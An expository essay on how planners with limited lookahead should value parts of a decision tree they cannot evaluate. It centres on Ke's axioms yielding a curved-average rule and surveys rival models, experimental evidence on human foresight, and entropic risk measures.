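# How planning agents with limited foresight should value futures they cannot evaluate

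## The problem of a planner that sees only the first steps

Planning with limited foresight means choosing a first step when one can work out only some of what comes later. Chess players and chess programs face this problem on almost every move, and households face it when deciding how much to save. The planner can reason through the near steps exactly, but what comes after them also affects how good the first step is, so the planner has to estimate the value of that later part without working it out. Economists and decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing this, and designers of planning programs have developed their own.

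### Decision trees and backward induction

A decision tree is the usual way to represent this problem. It is a set of options, each of which is either a final outcome or another set of options. *Boundedly rational backward induction* (Ke, 2019) lists the options in curly brackets. For example, {0, 1} is a choice between outcomes worth 0 and 1, and {2, {0, 1}} is a choice between taking 2 immediately and moving on to the choice {0, 1}.

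A branch can also end in a lottery, which is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In expected utility theory, each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the planner wants it, and the value of a lottery is the sum of each utility multiplied by its probability. A 60% chance of an outcome with utility 3 and a 40% chance of one with utility 0 come to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, so the planner is indifferent between this lottery and a certain outcome with utility 1.8. A tree can therefore have a single number at the end of each branch, whether the branch ends in a certain outcome or a lottery.

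A planner with unlimited time solves such a tree from the far end. It replaces each of the last choices with the value of its best outcome, then does the same for the choices one stage earlier, and so on back to the start. In {2, {0, 1}}, it replaces {0, 1} with 1, which leaves {2, 1}, and then takes 2. Economists call this backward induction. An aggregator is a rule that combines the values of several branches into one value for the point they start from. Backward induction uses the maximum as its aggregator, because the planner will be free to take the best branch when it reaches that point and can ignore the others.

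Backward induction requires a planner to evaluate every ending. With n options at each point and d stages there are n^d endings, so thirty options over ten stages give about 590 trillion. Lilico (2003), in *Limited Foresight*, contrasts noughts and crosses, which a patient person could solve by going through all the final positions, with chess, where nobody picks an opening move that way. Ke makes the same point with a theorem that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913. Actual chess games have different results, but if both players carried out full backward induction, every game would have the same result, because either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw.

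Lilico argues that the problem is common, even in decisions much simpler than chess. He modelled the planner's reasoning as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states, and penalised the planner for each state. A problem with just two stages, two actions and two possible payoffs took seven states to solve. A complete solution stopped being worthwhile once the penalty per state reached 1/128 of the payoff that the planner might lose by not looking ahead. Lilico offers no way to tell whether that penalty is high or low for a real person, so the figure is suggestive at best.

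*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2016) gives more direct evidence that people look only a few steps ahead. In its experiment, 154 people played a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. Backward induction shows that a player can win by leaving the opponent with five items and then with one. The arithmetic is equally easy at both stages. Yet over 1,060 games, players in a winning position made the wrong move 8 to 12% of the time with six to eight items left, and less than 2% of the time with two to four left. Among players who trained first, the error rate early in the game was as high as 35% in their first four rounds. Practice then removed most of the mistakes, so how far ahead a person can see in a given game changes with experience.

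Suppose a planner evaluates only a fixed number of stages exactly, by reasoning back from the best later choice. That number is its lookahead depth, κ (kappa). The continuation from a point in the tree is everything that can still happen after it. Exact evaluation stops at the edge of the lookahead, where the planner has to supply some other value.

### A tree with three options

Ke illustrates the difficulty with a planner that has three options:

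- a sure 1.8
- the subtree {2, {0, 1.5, 3}}
- the subtree {0, 1}

With κ = 1, the planner solves the first choice inside each option exactly, so {0, 1} is worth 1. The middle option is worth the larger of 2 and the value of {0, 1.5, 3}, but the planner cannot see far enough ahead to evaluate {0, 1.5, 3}.

The best ending there is plainly 3, but the three numbers stand in for a continuation too large for the planner to solve. The planner has only an overall impression of that continuation, which Ke calls "foggy". It could turn this impression into a number by taking the maximum, the plain average or the minimum. The last column below gives the value of the middle option for a planner with κ = 0, which must also apply its rule to the first choice inside that option.

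| Rule past the edge | Value of {0, 1.5, 3} | Middle option, κ = 1 | Middle option, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plain average | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With κ = 1, all three planners choose the middle option, because the 2 inside it already beats 1.8. The planner that uses the maximum then plans to go on to {0, 1.5, 3}, while the other two plan to take the 2. A small change can make the first move depend on the rule too. If the 2 were 1.7, the planners that use the average and the minimum would take the sure 1.8, while the one that uses the maximum would still pick the middle option. With the original numbers and κ = 0, the plain average values the middle option at 1.75, just below 1.8.

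The planner with κ = 1 and the plain average is somewhat lucky in the original tree. It picks the middle option, intending to take the 2. Once it gets there, {0, 1.5, 3} is within its lookahead, so it values that branch at 3 instead of 1.5. It switches to that branch and ends up with 3. Ke assumes throughout that the lookahead moves forward with the planner, so the planner may revise its plan at every step.

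Many values lie between the plain average and the minimum, and the standard tool for describing them is the certainty equivalent, from the theory of gambles. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose a coin toss pays £100 or nothing, and a person's utility for money is its square root. Then £100 has utility 10 and nothing has utility 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 5. A sure £25 also has utility 5, so the certainty equivalent is £25, while the average payment is £50.

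The certainty equivalent is below £50 because the square root function is concave. Its curve flattens as it rises, so a loss lowers utility by more than an equal gain raises it. Starting from £50, losing £50 lowers this person's utility by 7.1 units, while gaining £50 raises it by only 2.9. With a straight line, the certainty equivalent would equal the average, and with a convex curve, which steepens as it rises, it would be above the average.

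A planner can treat unseen branches as a gamble too. If the possible values are 0, 1.5 and 3, each equally likely, the planner averages their square roots to get about 0.99, then squares that to value the subtree at about 0.97. This is between the minimum of 0 and the plain average of 1.5. The numbers in the tree are already utilities, so a curve like this adds caution to any risk aversion they already include.

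### Fixed rules for what lies past the edge

Several economists had modelled limited foresight before Ke, and they generally picked one way of handling the part of the problem the planner cannot see. The simplest is to act as if the problem ended where the planner's foresight ends. Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition*, proposed such a model, in which people choose each mental operation as if it were their last. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, in *Costly Information Acquisition*, tested it on a small search game. In one version, the player chooses among a sure $1, a project that pays $21 with probability 0.09, and a project that pays $10 with probability 0.76. For $1, the player can find out whether an uncertain project pays, and can then search again or take the best winner found so far.

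A player who treats the next search as the last values each project by its expected improvement on the $1 in hand, minus the cost of the search. This is 0.09 × 20 − 1 = $0.80 for the long shot and 0.76 × 9 − 1 = $5.84 for the likelier project, so the player investigates the likelier one. The best policy starts with the long shot, since the likelier project will still be there if the long shot fails. The player's calculation omits the value of being able to search again.

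In five games where the two policies disagree, 129 subjects followed the short-sighted rule on 63% of first moves and the best policy on 34%. Calculating the expected payoffs for the game above gives $7.11 for the best policy and $7.03 for the short-sighted one, so the mistake cost only eight cents on average there. The result is decent evidence about how people search, but it provides little evidence about how the rule performs when the neglected part of the future matters a great deal.

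The rule is also hard to apply to other problems, because it needs something to collect at the stopping point, like the best project found so far. Ke's tree has payoffs only at its ends. A planner that imagined stopping in front of {0, 1.5, 3} would have collected nothing, and if that is valued at 0, the rule gives the same value there as the minimum.

The players in Philippe Jehiel's models know that the game goes on. *Learning Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) restates his 1995 model, in which two players alternate moves in a repeated game. Each player maximises the discounted average payoff over a limited horizon and correctly forecasts play within it. Payoffs past the horizon don't enter the average.

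Lilico gives a small example of how this differs from assuming that the problem ends. Going down gives a reward of 1 and ends the problem. Going up leads to a second choice, where up gives 2 and down gives 0 but leads to something better that the planner cannot yet see. A planner that assumes the problem ends after the second choice goes up, expecting to get the 2. Jehiel's planner has learned from experience that it would go down at the second choice, although it cannot see why, so it values going up at 0 and takes the 1. The best plan is to go up and then down, so Jehiel's planner makes the worse first move even though its forecast is more accurate.

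Lilico reports that Ariel Rubinstein objected to both approaches. In Jehiel's approach, players take their own later moves as given, even though they will be free to choose them. In the second, players think the game ends at the horizon, and they can be wrong about their own later moves while their opponents predict them correctly. Lilico thinks the second approach works best for finite problems with a single agent who is unaware of the limit, which is close to Ke's setting.

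*Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) does assign a value to what comes after the horizon, but a random one. The player still forecasts correctly for a set number of periods, but its assessment of later payoffs depends on a "state of mind" that varies by chance. Such a player might rate {0, 1.5, 3} at 1 on one occasion and at 2.5 on another, so it would take the 2 the first time and the far branch the second. Lilico notes that guesses past the horizon can make cooperation the only equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate.

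*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models players who see different numbers of stages ahead and are unsure how far their opponents see. According to Ke, who describes the 2018 version of the model, these players value an action past the edge of their foresight at the midpoint between its best and worst payoffs. If the possible payoffs are {0, 1.5, 3}, the midpoint and the plain average are both 1.5, because the middle payoff is halfway between the other two. If they are {0, 0.3, 3}, the midpoint is still 1.5, but the average drops to 1.1. The midpoint rule is simple to state, but it ignores how many of the endings are good.

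These rules all concern the payoffs that the planner will reach, whereas *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents and Aggregate Shocks* (Islah and Light, 2025) simplifies the planner's surroundings. Its agents forecast economic variables such as interest rates for N periods and then assume that these stay constant, either at the last forecast value or at some average of past values. They still optimise their own decisions over an infinite horizon. With N = 0, an agent that cares about the exchange rate treats today's rate as permanent, even though it knows that a recession may come next period. With N = 1, it allows for one rate under growth and another under recession, and holds each constant from then on. As in Ke's model, the agent replans as the forecast window moves forward. This rule would have nothing to hold constant in Ke's tree, where only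 the planner's own choices are unsettled.

In an economy, what agents assume about the time beyond their horizon can also change what happens then. Islah and Light simulated a standard model of saving and measured how much average capital fluctuated. The standard deviation was 0.265 with a horizon of N = 0, 0.324 with N = 1 and 0.377 with N = 2, compared with 0.483 in a common approximation that doesn't limit foresight. Agents who expect stability save in a way that makes the economy more stable. Forecast errors therefore grew as the horizon lengthened, although they must eventually shrink as foresight becomes complete. Islah and Light compare their agents to AlphaGo, the Go program, which searches some moves ahead and uses a trained neural network to value the positions where the search stops.

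A modeller can defend any of these rules as tractable, or as a fair description of how some people behave in some setting. Neither defence establishes what {0, 1.5, 3} is worth to a planner who is one stage too far away to evaluate it, and the candidates so far include 0, 0.97, 1.5, 3 and a random draw. To justify a choice, Ke starts from simple consistency conditions on the planner's preferences and works out which aggregators satisfy them.

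## The conditions that lead to an averaging rule

Ke's conditions apply to a planner's preferences over whole decision trees. Given any two trees, or a tree and a lottery, the planner either prefers one or finds them equally good, so an observer could learn its preferences by offering it choices. Ke studies a single planner and leaves out games, because players in a game can depart from backward induction for reasons other than limited foresight, such as expecting opponents to make mistakes or caring about fairness.

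Two background assumptions are standard in economics. The first is that the planner ranks everything consistently, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The second is that it ranks lotteries by expected utility. The first assumption excludes a planner that values the unseen part of a tree at random, as Jehiel's players do, because that planner might prefer a tree to a guaranteed payoff of 2 one day and choose the payoff over the same tree the next.

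### The axioms

Ke starts with a planner that has κ = 0, which cannot solve even a single choice exactly, and imposes five conditions on it.

Monotonicity means that improving a branch improves the tree, so the planner must prefer {2, 3} to {1, 3}. Backward induction values both trees at 3, their best ending, so a fully rational planner satisfies only the weak form of monotonicity, in which improving a branch never makes a tree worse. The strict form excludes several simple rules. The minimum gives {0, 2} and {0, 3} the same value, and the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs gives {0, 0.3, 3} and {0, 1.5, 3} the same value.

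Under disjoint set betweenness, merging two trees with no branches in common produces a tree that ranks between the two originals or level with one of them. If the planner prefers {Win} to {Draw, Lose}, then {Win, Draw, Lose} can be no better than {Win} and no worse than {Draw, Lose}. Ke's planner can therefore value a tree less for having bad branches, but not just for being large. A planner that disliked size itself might violate the condition by finding p and q equally good yet preferring either one alone to {p, q}.

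Indifference to trivial extensions means that a step with only one option changes nothing, so {0, 3} and {{0, 3}} are equally good.

Continuity means that tiny changes in the endings don't cause jumps in value. If the planner strictly prefers {0, 3} to {1, 1.5}, it must still prefer it when the 3 is reduced by a small enough amount.

Together, these four conditions imply that a tree's value depends only on the values of its branches, rises with each of them, and lies between the best and the worst. They still allow many different rules, since the planner could use one rule for trees with two branches and an unrelated rule for trees with three.

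The fifth condition, preference for accentuating swaps, removes most of that freedom. Ke argues that an outcome in a small group gets more attention than one in a large group, so swapping a better outcome into the smaller group for a worse one should never make the tree less attractive. For example, swapping the win and the draw in {{Win, Lose}, {Draw}} gives {{Draw, Lose}, {Win}}. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the plain average values the original tree at 0.5 and the new one at 0.625. Full backward induction values both at 1, which the condition also allows.

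Ke then considers planners with some foresight. Under the axiom of limited perfect foresight, a planner that can solve every tree of some depth can also solve every shallower tree. A planner that solved all two-stage trees but valued {0, 1} at 0.5 would violate it. Given this axiom, κ can be inferred from the planner's choices as the greatest depth at which it values every tree at its best ending. For example, κ is 1 for a planner that values all one-stage trees correctly but would give up {2, {0, 1.5, 3}}, whose best ending is 3, for a sure 2.1.

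Another axiom requires the planner to rank subtrees past the edge of the lookahead consistently. With κ = 1 and the plain average, replacing {0, 1.5, 3} with {0, 1.5} lowers the value of {1, {0, 1.5, 3}} from 1.5 to 1. The same replacement doesn't change the value of {2, {0, 1.5, 3}}, because 2 is higher than either subtree's average. The axiom allows this, but the replacement must never make a tree better when it happens past the edge. The planner must also have the same attitude to risk wherever a lottery appears in the tree. Ke applies the five earlier conditions to this ranking of unseen subtrees, so the strict half of monotonicity only has to hold past the edge.

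### The formula

Ke proves that a planner satisfies these axioms if and only if it values trees in one particular way. For the first κ stages, it gives each choice the value of its best branch. Past that point, it values a subtree a with branches a₁, …, aₙ at

U(a) = f⁻¹((1/n) Σ f(U(aᵢ)))

Here U is the value of a branch and f is a continuous, strictly increasing function. The planner applies f to each branch's value, takes the plain average of the results, and then applies the inverse of f. Mathematicians call this a quasi-arithmetic mean, and a simpler name is a curved average. If f is a straight line, the curved average equals the plain average. The earlier calculation that valued {0, 1.5, 3} at about 0.97 used the square root as f.

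The maximum and the minimum don't fit the formula exactly, but a curved average can come arbitrarily close to either if f bends sharply enough.

The planner's preferences determine κ exactly. They determine the utility U of lotteries up to a choice of scale and origin, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature, and once U is fixed, they determine f up to scale and origin too. Replacing f with 2f + 5, for instance, changes no values, because applying the inverse function cancels the doubling and the added 5. An observer with enough data on a planner's choices could therefore work out separately how far it sees and how it values what it cannot see.

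The weights are equal partly because Ke writes a tree as a set, so its branches have no order and nothing marks one as more likely than another. A planner that knew it usually ended up on a particular branch could not use that knowledge in this setup.

### Why regrouping leads to an average

The proof builds f the way economists derive a person's utility for money from 50–50 gambles. It assigns utility 1 to the best lottery and 0 to the worst, and sets f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. It then takes the sure value that the planner considers exactly as good as the tree {1, 0} and sets f to 1/2 there. If that value is 0.2, for example, then f(0.2) = 1/2. Next, it sets f to 3/4 at the sure value that matches {1, {1, 0}} and to 1/4 at the one that matches {0, {1, 0}}. Repeating this fixes f at more and more points, and continuity determines it everywhere else.

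This f must also give the right values for trees that played no part in building it. For that, Ke needs a regrouping property, where ~ means "is exactly as good as":

{{a, b}, {c, d}} ~ {{a, c}, {b, d}}

Suppose b is better than c. The swap condition covers groups of equal size, and all the groups here have two members, so exchanging b and c cannot make the tree worse. The groups are still equal in size after the exchange, so exchanging b and c back cannot make the tree worse either. The two arrangements must therefore be equally good.

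The regrouping condition excludes some rules that look reasonable. A cautious planner might give the worse of two branches twice the weight of the better one. The value it assigns to a pair rises whenever either branch improves, and always lies between the two. It values {0, 3} at 1 and {1, 2} at 4/3, so it values {{0, 3}, {1, 2}} at 10/9. If the same four endings are grouped as {{0, 1}, {2, 3}}, the pairs are worth 1/3 and 7/3, and the whole tree is worth 1. Ke's axioms allow caution, but only through the shape of f, not through extra weight on the lowest-ranked branch.

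The mathematician János Aczél proved that a rule for combining two branches must be a curved average if it is continuous, strictly increasing and symmetric, has the regrouping property, and gives two equal branches their common value.

For three branches, Ke adds a fourth that is exactly as good as the whole tree. By betweenness, this addition leaves the tree's value unchanged. The planner can then treat the four branches as two pairs and use the formula for two. If V is the value of the whole tree, this gives

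f(V) = ¼[f(U(a₁)) + f(U(a₂)) + f(U(a₃)) + f(V)]

Subtracting ¼f(V) from both sides leaves ¾f(V) on the left, so f(V) is the plain average of the other three terms. The same method extends the formula to any number of branches without changing f.

### Two ways to read the average

In one of Ke's two interpretations of the formula, the planner has a rough overall impression of the unseen part and divides its attention evenly at each choice point. In {2, {0, 1.5, 3}}, a planner with κ = 0 gives half its attention to the 2 and one sixth to each of the other three endings. With a linear f, the value is ½ × 2 + ⅙ × (0 + 1.5 + 3) = 1.75, the same as averaging the inner group first. This interpretation makes the rule easier to believe as psychology, because the planner averages only once, with weights that depend on the shape of the tree, and doesn't have to work through the tree stage by stage,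 which it is supposed to be unable to do.

In the other interpretation, the planner knows the structure of the tree but cannot predict its own later choices, or doesn't trust them. It therefore acts as if it will choose each branch past the edge with equal probability. Ke calls this belief Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's principle that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one. The function f then describes how much the planner dislikes being unable to predict itself.

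Both interpretations use the same formula, so choices alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters more to someone deciding whether to adopt the rule. A crude impression need not be wrong about anything in particular, but the belief in random choice is false in Ke's model, because when the planner reaches a later choice, it picks the branch it then likes best. Whether a real planner should treat its later choices as random depends on what the unseen part contains.

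### Changing plans with fixed tastes

The formula also explains why the planner in the running example, with κ = 1 and the plain average, plans to take the 2 but then takes the 3. The planner averages the values {0, 1.5, 3} while their subtree is beyond its lookahead, then uses the maximum once its first move brings the subtree within range.

Economists call such behaviour time-inconsistent because the planner departs from its plan although nothing in the tree has changed. The usual explanation is a change in tastes. Someone might plan to save next month's pay, then find spending more tempting once the money arrives. Ke's planner has the same utilities throughout. It prefers 3 to 2 from the start but doesn't yet see that it will be able to get the 3. Its utilities therefore provide a clear standard for judging how well it did, whereas with changing tastes it is hard to say whether the earlier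 or later preferences should count.

The planner doesn't expect to revise its plans, even if it has revised them many times before. Ke compares the planner to an amateur with a Rubik's Cube, who plans a few moves and then finds the plan less appealing as the cube changes.

Neither revising a plan at each step nor seeing further guarantees a good result. In the tree {{3, {2, 4.4}}, {2, 4}}, a variant of one of Ke's examples, a planner with κ = 0 and the plain average values the first option at 3.1 and the second at 3, so it takes the first. It then prefers {2, 4.4}, worth 3.2, to the 3, and finishes with 4.4. With κ = 1, the planner can see the 4 in the second option but not the 4.4 in the first, which it values at 3.2, so it takes the second option and finishes with 4.

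### The axioms as advice

The strict half of monotonicity is hard to defend as advice because it requires the planner to mark down a subtree for options that the planner would never take. The table below shows the plain average's values for some trees past the edge. Since a set cannot contain the same outcome twice, 0′ stands for a different outcome that is exactly as bad as 0.

| Tree | Plain average | Best ending |
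|---|---|---|
| {0, 3} | 1.5 | 3 |
| {0, 0′, 3} | 1 | 3 |
| {{0, 0′}, 3} | 1.5 | 3 |
| {0, {0′, 3}} | 0.75 | 3 |

Adding a second bad option to {0, 3} cuts its value from 1.5 to 1, and putting the two bad options in their own group restores it to 1.5. If the alternative is a sure 1.2, the planner chooses {0, 3} over it but rejects {0, 0′, 3}. Whoever draws the tree can therefore change the decision by listing another bad option, or change it back by grouping the bad options together.

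In each of these trees, the planner would get the 3. Even with κ = 0, it can rank final outcomes, so it takes the 3 when it reaches {0, 3}. In the nested trees it also gets the 3, because it compares the 3, or the group that contains it, with options worth 0. The planner that chooses the sure 1.2 therefore gives up 1.8 to avoid a mistake it would never have made. Marking down a future for its bad options makes more sense for a planner that might choose badly later.

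The swap condition has a weakness too. Ke gives the example of someone choosing among bags and jackets who likes trees that keep the bags in one group and the jackets in another. Swapping the best bag with a jacket might give the bag more attention, but the person may still prefer the tidy arrangement. This preference violates the axiom, but it can be sensible, because similar things may be easier to find later if they are kept together.

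Ke defends the theory as a description of preferences that people reveal through their choices. The axioms set out how a planner may depart from full rationality when it cannot see to the end, and one can test each axiom by offering people trees. On this view, a person who ignores 0′ is evidence against the theory and hasn't necessarily made a mistake. That is a fair defence of a descriptive theory, but it is less help to someone designing a planner. The theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must use a curved average, so recommending that average requires a separate reason to accept the axioms. The strict half of monotonicity most needs such support.

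### How far ahead people look

Most of the experimental evidence is about κ. In the largest study, *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues analysed 10,071 rounds of a game from the American television show *The Price Is Right*, broadcast between 1979 and 2021. Three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 up to 100. Each may stop after one spin or spin again and add the two results. Whoever gets closest to 100 without going over reaches a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars.

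The first contestant has to beat two others and should stop only with 70 or more. The second, if already ahead of the first, should stop with 60 or more. Overall, 93.4% of the first contestants' decisions were optimal, but most decisions in this game are easy. In the harder cases, where the first spin landed near the stopping point, only 72.9% were optimal. First contestants should have spun again in 49.1% of these cases but did so in 23.3%. If the expected value of the showcase is $30,000, mistakenly stopping at 60 costs the first contestant $1,189 on average.

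Limited foresight would explain why first contestants stop too early. Someone who thinks only about the next contestant is trying to beat one person instead of two, and a lower score is enough for that. Second contestants have only one opponent left to play, so looking one step ahead gives them the same answer as full backward induction. If limited foresight is the cause, they should be less prone to stopping early. Their errors were in fact more balanced, and they spun only slightly too little.

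Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimated that 41% of decisions fitted one-step foresight. They also tested whether contestants simply dislike knocking themselves out by going over 100. A model that included this dislike explained the first contestants' caution fairly well, but it underestimated how often second contestants would spin. In the harder cases, they spun 11.2 percentage points more often than that model predicted, compared with 1.4 points more often than the foresight model predicted. Under some alternative assumptions, such as strong risk aversion, the dislike did help explain decisions, so it may play a small part.

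The share of decisions that fitted one-step foresight fell from 65% in the earliest of four periods to 18% in the latest. This suggests that contestants learned from earlier episodes or from other people's advice. The data include only one decision per contestant, so the 41% could mean either that some people always look one step ahead or that everyone sometimes does.

These results have little bearing on the aggregator, because the short-sighted contestants in the model ignore the third contestant altogether, and the study didn't compare this with other ways of valuing what lies beyond their foresight.

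Records of what people look at give more direct evidence. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, had people bargain over three rounds while a computer recorded which amounts they looked at. Backward induction requires a player to start with the amount at stake in the last round, but untrained players didn't look at the amounts in the right order, or for long enough, to do this.

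Perfect play in that game meant offering $1.25, and an equal split was $2.50. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* reports average offers of $2.11 to other people and $1.84 to robots that the players knew would play perfectly. After instruction in backward induction, the average offer to robots fell to $1.22. Fairness to a robot makes little sense, so fairness probably accounts for most of the 27-cent difference between offers to people and offers to robots. The further 62-cent drop after instruction suggests that limited calculation was the bigger cause of the high offers. Because the search records and the offers agree, this is good evidence that the players had a short lookahead. The drop after instruction also adds to the evidence that training can lengthen lookahead.

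Rampal's experiments with the item-removal game also show that people take account of how far ahead others can see. About half of the subjects in the first experiment practised for 12 rounds and then played against a mixture of trained and untrained opponents. Each player could ask to move first or second. The second mover can always force a win, but winning as the first mover paid 500 units, compared with 200 for winning as the second mover and 50 for losing. Asking to move first is therefore a bet that the opponent will make a mistake. For a risk-neutral player, the bet is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is at least one third, since ⅓ × 500 + ⅔ × 50 = 200.

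Trained players were significantly more likely to ask to move first when they knew that their opponent was untrained. In a second experiment, players knew only how their opponent had done in a similar game against a computer, and they were more likely to take the bet against someone who had lost. Rampal found that a model with limited foresight fitted the data better than two families of rival models. In one family, players differ in how many rounds of "what does she think I will do" they work through. In the other, players make random errors, but less often when an error would lose them more. None of these comparisons tested one way of valuing the unseen part against another, so they are also evidence about κ and not about the aggregator.

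### Stopping at a large loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, a study of how people prune decision trees, is more informative about the aggregator. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 people a planning task with no opponents, which makes it closer to Ke's setting than the games are. The subjects moved among six boxes on a screen, with two possible moves from each box. Every move had a fixed payoff, and the aim was to earn as much as possible over two to eight moves. The subjects first learned the map of moves thoroughly. On half the trials, they had to enter their last two to four moves all at once, so they had to think ahead.

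Most payoffs were +20, −20 or +140 pence. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the subject's group. In the −140 group, there was always an equally good route that avoided the large loss. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes went through it. For example, a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 leaves the subject 70 pence ahead. But a subject who stops thinking at the loss and counts the rest as zero values that route at −70.

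Huys and colleagues fitted a model in which people may stop looking ahead after any move, with one probability after a large loss and another after all other moves. The estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 subjects. People in the −70 and −100 groups pruned about as readily as people in the −140 group, even though doing so cost them money, so Huys and colleagues regard pruning as a reflex that people don't adjust to its consequences. The best version of the model predicted 91% of choices, while a model in which people search the whole tree predicted 77%.

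Simple loss aversion didn't explain the pattern. The subjects weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains of the same size, but the evidence for pruning remained after the model allowed for this.

The study's findings make κ harder to apply to people. Ke's planner sees the same number of stages along every branch, whereas these subjects tended to see less far along branches with a large loss. The weight they gave to outcomes also fell gradually with depth. If a person has an 80% chance of continuing after each move, an outcome three moves further on gets a weight of 0.8³, or about half. Ke defines κ as the depth at which a planner solves every tree correctly, so a person who sees far along most branches but stops at losses would have a low κ. The comparison is loose, though, because Ke's trees have payoffs only at their ends.

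The model gives a value of zero to whatever lies past a cut. Huys and colleagues also tried replacing the zero with the average value that the subject had experienced from that box onwards, but this didn't improve the fit enough to justify the change. This is some evidence against averaging, at least in this task. But that average came from past experience, and none of the fitted models averaged over the branches ahead. A strongly concave f could also lead people to avoid subtrees with a large loss, because one very bad ending would pull the average down. The study wasn't designed to separate that explanation from pruning.

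Subjects with more symptoms of mild depression pruned more after large losses. Huys and colleagues suspected that the brain chemical serotonin was involved, because it is linked to depression and to how people hold back after punishment. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* studied people with depression but did not measure brain chemistry, so it cannot settle whether serotonin is responsible.

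A direct test of the aggregator would add poor endings to an unseen subtree while keeping its best ending the same. Ke's theory predicts that people will then accept a smaller sure payment in place of the subtree, while full backward induction predicts no change. None of these experiments ran this test. The size of the drop in the payment would also give information about how sharply f bends.

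## What concavity changes, and when it helps

Ke's theorem allows any continuous, strictly increasing f, and different choices of f give an unseen subtree very different values. The table below shows this for the running example, where the options are a sure 1.8, {2, {0, 1.5, 3}} and {0, 1}. The planner has κ = 0, so it also applies f to the first choice inside the middle option.

| f(u) | Value of {0, 1.5, 3} | Value of middle option | First choice | Final result |
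|---|---|---|---|---|
| −exp(−2u) | 0.52 | 0.84 | sure 1.8 | 1.8 |
| √u | 0.97 | 1.44 | sure 1.8 | 1.8 |
| u | 1.5 | 1.75 | sure 1.8 | 1.8 |
| u² | 1.94 | 1.97 | middle option | 2 |
| exp(2u) | 2.48 | 2.29 | middle option | 3 |

A planner using the plain average or either concave function chooses the sure 1.8, while one using either convex function chooses the middle option. There, the planner with u² takes the 2 because it values the alternative subtree at 1.94. The planner with exp(2u) goes on and gets the 3. Among functions of the form u^γ, an exponent of only about 1.15 is enough to change the first choice.

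With κ = 1, the 2 is in view, so all five planners enter the middle option and end up with 3. If the 2 were 1.7, the planners with u² and exp(2u) would still enter the middle option, while the other three would choose 1.8.

The values approach the maximum or the minimum only slowly as f bends. Even with f(u) = u¹⁰, {0, 1.5, 3} is worth 2.69.

### Comparing two planners

Ke defines unpredictability aversion by comparing planners. Ann and Bob each choose between a lottery and a subtree that extends beyond both planners' foresight. Ann is more unpredictability-averse than Bob if Bob chooses the subtree whenever Ann does. Ke proves that this holds exactly when the two have the same utilities for lotteries and Ann's f is a concave transformation of Bob's, meaning that f_Ann = g(f_Bob) for some increasing, concave g. Their lookahead depths can differ, because the comparison covers only such subtrees.

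A concave g makes Ann more cautious because applying a concave function to numbers and then averaging never gives more than averaging first and then applying the function. Ann therefore never values an unseen subtree more than Bob does. For example, if Bob uses u² and Ann uses u, then g is the square root, and she values {0, 1.5, 3} at 1.5 while he values it at 1.94.

When f is smooth, −f″/f′ measures the aversion at each value of u, where f′ is the slope of f and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by f′ removes the scale of f, which has no effect on choices. For u^γ the measure is (1 − γ)/u, so it is 1/(2u) for the square root, 0 for the straight line and −1/u for u². For −exp(−2u) it is 2 everywhere.

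One planner is more averse than another only if its measure is at least as large at every value of u, so some pairs of planners can't be ranked. For example, the square root has the larger measure below u = 0.25, and −exp(−2u) has the larger one above it. The square root gives {0, 0.1} a lower value than the exponential does (0.025 compared with 0.048), but it gives {0, 1.5, 3} a higher value, as shown in the table.

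### The entropic value

The exponential function is the most common choice of f in the literature on risk-averse planning. For branches worth u₁, …, uₙ, it gives the entropic value

V = −(1/θ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−θuᵢ)]

This is the curved average with f(u) = −exp(−θu), and a larger θ means more caution. V approaches the plain average as θ approaches 0, and the worst branch as θ grows without limit. A negative θ gives more influence to the good branches. For example, θ = −2 gives the same values as f(u) = exp(2u). Sign conventions differ between papers. A positive parameter means caution in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), but risk-seeking in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025).

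When the branches have similar values, the entropic value is roughly the plain average minus θ/2 times their variance. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) gives this approximation in slightly different notation. With θ = 2, {1.4, 1.6} has variance 0.01, and both the approximation and the exact formula give 1.49. The approximation fails when the branches differ a lot. For {0, 1.5, 3}, which has variance 1.5, it gives 0, while the exact value is 0.52.

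Adding a constant to every branch adds the same constant to the entropic value, a convenient property that the square root lacks. With θ = 2, {0, 3} is worth 0.35 and {10, 13} is worth 10.35. The square root values them at 0.75 and 11.45, which are 0.75 and 0.05 below their averages. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) credits Müller (2007) with a proof implying that only exponential functions and straight lines have this property.

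The property matters most when the planner collects rewards along the way. It lets the planner decide from its current position without tracking what it has already collected, since past rewards add the same amount to every future. Marthe and colleagues cite proofs that the entropic value is the only non-linear rule of its kind that a planner can calculate stage by stage in such problems. In Ke's trees, rewards come only at the ends, so the planner can use any f.

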